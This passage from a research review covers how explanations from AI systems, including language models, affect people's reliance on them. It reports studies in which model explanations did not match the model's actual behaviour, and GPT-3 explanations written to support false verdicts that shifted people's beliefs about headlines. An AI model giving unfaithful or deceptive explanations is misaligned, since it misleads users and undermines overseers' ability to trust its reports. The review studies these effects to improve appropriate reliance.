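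An average near zero can also combine benefits and harms. In Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, the measures researchers tried, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Within a single study, a gain when the AI's advice is right can hide a loss when it is wrong, as happened with beer reviews. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy cannot show this unless the original papers report results for right and wrong advice separately.

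The pooled results are also mainly about advice. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two was better alone. Partners who divide the work don't need to judge each other's every answer as much, but they do need to know more about who is doing what. Researchers can learn little about which explanations help with this by pooling more experiments on explained advice.

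## Language models as partners: explanations in fluent text

In most of the experiments on advice, researchers had to build the explanations or write them by hand. A chatbot based on a language model usually adds a paragraph supporting its answer without being asked, on almost any subject. The paragraph reads just as smoothly when the answer is wrong.

Language models produce explanations differently from the systems described so far. Grad-CAM calculates which parts of an X-ray influenced the output, and a belief-desire-intention agent looks up the belief and the goal that led to its action. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes what produced the answer. For example, a model asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil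 may answer no, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million inhabitants. This argument supports the answer whether or not the model compared these numbers before answering.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine mistook its responses, at least in part, for an account of how it had reached its answers, especially when a response listed steps or sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this interpretation.

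### Whether stated reasons match behaviour

To test whether a language model's explanations are faithful to how it reached its answers, researchers have often planted a cue in the question to push the model towards a certain answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cue. Newer models follow such cues less often, so researchers learn less about them from these tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

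They gave 18 models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and two other families, decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained itself. Five models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

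gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, depending on the model. By subject, they were highest for diabetes (42.8 percent) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0 percent).

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Under its stated principle it would have continued again, whereas a preference for sparing women would fit both choices. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

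Better predictions do not prove that an explanation describes the model's own process. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2 percent with their own explanations and 28.0 percent with the substitutes. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that the substitutes lack. But the substitutes still produced most of the gain.

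Models made the predictions in this test, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They were right 61.4 percent of the time when they had seen only its first answer, and 63.4 percent when they had also read its explanation. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As with the rules for insulin advice, people felt they understood the system better but were hardly more accurate at predicting it.

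The participants' comments indicate that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, which was apparently wrong.

### Quiz players with a computer teammate

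Before language models wrote their own explanations, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested computed ones in Quizbowl, a quiz in which the clues go from hard to easy and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Their system searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text that best matched the clues, and answered with the subject of that text. It could show players three things:

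- **Guesses:** its ten most likely answers, with scores.
- **Evidence:** passages from the texts that best matched the question.
- **Highlights:** the words in the question that had produced the match.

All three explanations came directly from the calculation that chose the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched them on and off in every combination, and analysed 1,983 answers by 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 by 30 novices. Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most, while evidence helped the novices most. Experts gained more when they had both, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read. With help, novices interrupted about as early as experts but were right less often, so the researchers conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much.

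The evidence panel also named the computer's top guess, so some of its benefit may come from that guess rather than the passages. Experts and novices also played under different conditions, since only the experts had opponents.

People can remain unconvinced by an answer even when they see the evidence that really produced it. For a question about Copernicus, the computer found a passage saying that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". This supported its correct guess, because the question mentioned that someone else had written the preface. Three experts still rejected the guess, and the researchers suspect the word "not" confused them.

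### When players let an AI answer for them

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) returned to the same kind of quiz with AI agents. The agents were based on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are no longer current. In 24 matches, 23 experienced players teamed up with agents chosen from a pool of 16. The matches tested two decisions: whether to let an AI act without seeing its answer first, and whether to adopt an answer after seeing it.

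The first decision was whether to mute an AI teammate in the rounds where anyone could interrupt. The AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer lost the team points, but the team could mute it for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence after the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

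Teams based the decision to mute their AI teammates mainly on how well the AI had recently done. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI teammates active. But only 9 percent of the decisions came at the best moment. 73 percent came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points, and 18 percent came too early, by almost ten questions on average.

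For the second decision, players agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence values and written explanations, and chose a final answer.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, before they saw the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| People and AIs together | 81.7% |

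This is complementary performance by a wide margin. The conditions favoured it, because the questions were meant to combine the strengths of people and AI, and each team could compare two AIs. Teams rarely made mistakes in using the advice. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to adopt a right answer, and gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7 percent of cases. However, when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time.

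Explanations and confidence values seem to have contributed little to this success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8 percent of cases and their own knowledge in 35.0 percent, but explanations in only 4.4 percent and confidence values in 2.2 percent. Teams that relied on confidence values were right barely more than half the time, and the values were not comparable because they came from different agents. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87 percent.

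Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation referred to specific clues in the question. But people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Because nobody assigned explanations at random, other differences between the agents or questions could account for these patterns.

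### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants answered eight two-option questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. They did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. They randomly varied whether Theta's responses included an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources, both, or neither.

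The first two columns of figures below are results from the experiment. The last two are calculations of how many decisions would be correct if the model were right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way.

| Theta's response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions, model 50% right | Correct decisions, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
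| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone improved appropriate reliance, as people followed right answers more often and wrong answers less often. If a model is usually right, however, showing explanations and sources together would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone, because the explanation persuades people to accept more of the model's many right answers, but always following the model would lead to even more.

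People could not tell from an explanation whether the answer was right. When they rated how well a response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51. Both kinds of explanation also made people more confident in their final answers.

People followed wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Most people therefore still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. In one such response, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave work out to about half. Only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may also have differed in other ways.

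The benefit of sources also has limits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the answer was wrong, those who did click got 37.0 percent of the questions right, against 24.2 percent for those who had links but ignored them, but people who choose to check may be more careful anyway. All the links led to real and relevant pages, which not every chatbot provides.

### Longer explanations and "I am sure"

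If people judge an explanation by its surface, its length and tone should also affect their judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 301 people to read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate how likely each was to be correct.

The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. They measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the information in the models'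 probabilities did not reach readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". More confident wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence in the answers. But people told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with a bare statement of confidence (0.57), so the extra text raised confidence equally in both.

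Verbal confidence can be useful if it is accurate. The models' wording had not depended on their internal confidence. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the two happened to match, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most people lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model in these experiments, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time. The same problem had arisen with confidence values for income predictions.

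### Good reasons for false claims

A language model can also generate arguments for a false claim on request. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", while the other also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had generated by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because".

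| Effect on belief (points on the scale) | False headline called true | True headline called false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Explanations thus made wrong verdicts considerably more harmful, especially for true headlines. Correct verdicts moved beliefs in the right direction, with or without explanations.

According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones, but the study measured the size of the change. This measure favors deceptive explanations. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The larger change may therefore reflect people's initial ratings as well as how convincing the text was.

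A preprint about the same research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on what protected people. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better protected, and deceptive explanations made them slightly more likely to believe false headlines.

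Checking an explanation's logic cannot reveal that a valid argument rests on false facts, and checking facts is difficult even for researchers. The preprint by Danry and colleagues includes the trivia statement that an aeroplane's black box is black. They classify it as true and label the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This statement was not among the headlines in the table.

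### Learning from errors

Users also learn how far to rely on a model by watching it fail. This can be difficult because models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

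The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore responded to errors, but much less than the difference in reliability justified, and they undervalued the most reliable tool most. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good description, or disliked the risk. The researchers had expected the bids to depend on whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams, but they found no significant difference.

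The experiment included no explanations. Telling people which diagrams are difficult for the tool might have helped them more than giving a reason for each drawing, because they had to decide whether to use the tool before they saw the result. The quiz players who muted their AI teammates faced the same kind of choice.

### Agents that work for hours

None of these experiments involved work like that of a programmer who gives a coding agent a task and returns hours later. The programmer also has to decide in advance how much to leave to the agent, and then has to judge far more than one answer. Anthis and colleagues note that people now use AI for large documents and codebases, and that it is unclear how far research on older tools applies to this use.

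The earlier findings suggest what the programmer might need to know, and the distinction between perceptual and cognitive explanations helps to sort it. The examples in this table are invented:

| Information | What the agent might report | Kind of content | How the programmer could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | It will separate the payment code before changing it. | Cognitive | Compare the plan with the changes |
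| Progress | The login page is finished and passes its tests. | Status | Read the test log or run the tests again |
| Uncertainty | It assumed that all prices are in euros. | Perceptual | Look at the specification |
| Reasons | It kept an old library because the new one lacks a function. | Argument about the code | Read the library's documentation |

A plan is most useful before the work starts, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. But it can go out of date, as when the Overcooked agent announced one sub-task and switched to another. The agent should state its assumptions prominently, because one wrong assumption can affect everything it does afterwards. Reasons for every small step would take a long time to read. If longer reports have the same effect as longer answers, they could also make the programmer more confident without exposing more errors.

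The distinction fits less well because much of what language models write is neither perceptual nor cognitive. The population of Brazil and the missing function, for example, are facts about the world that support a conclusion.

The other difficulty is that readers can no longer tell from an explanation's content where it came from. A language model can write a perceptual or a cognitive explanation without examining its own behaviour or looking up any stored goals. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures sounds like a cognitive explanation, but it did not govern the next decision. For a coding agent, separate software can record which files the agent changed and which tests it ran, much as the care robot logged the causes of its actions. The programmer can then compare the agent's account with that record.
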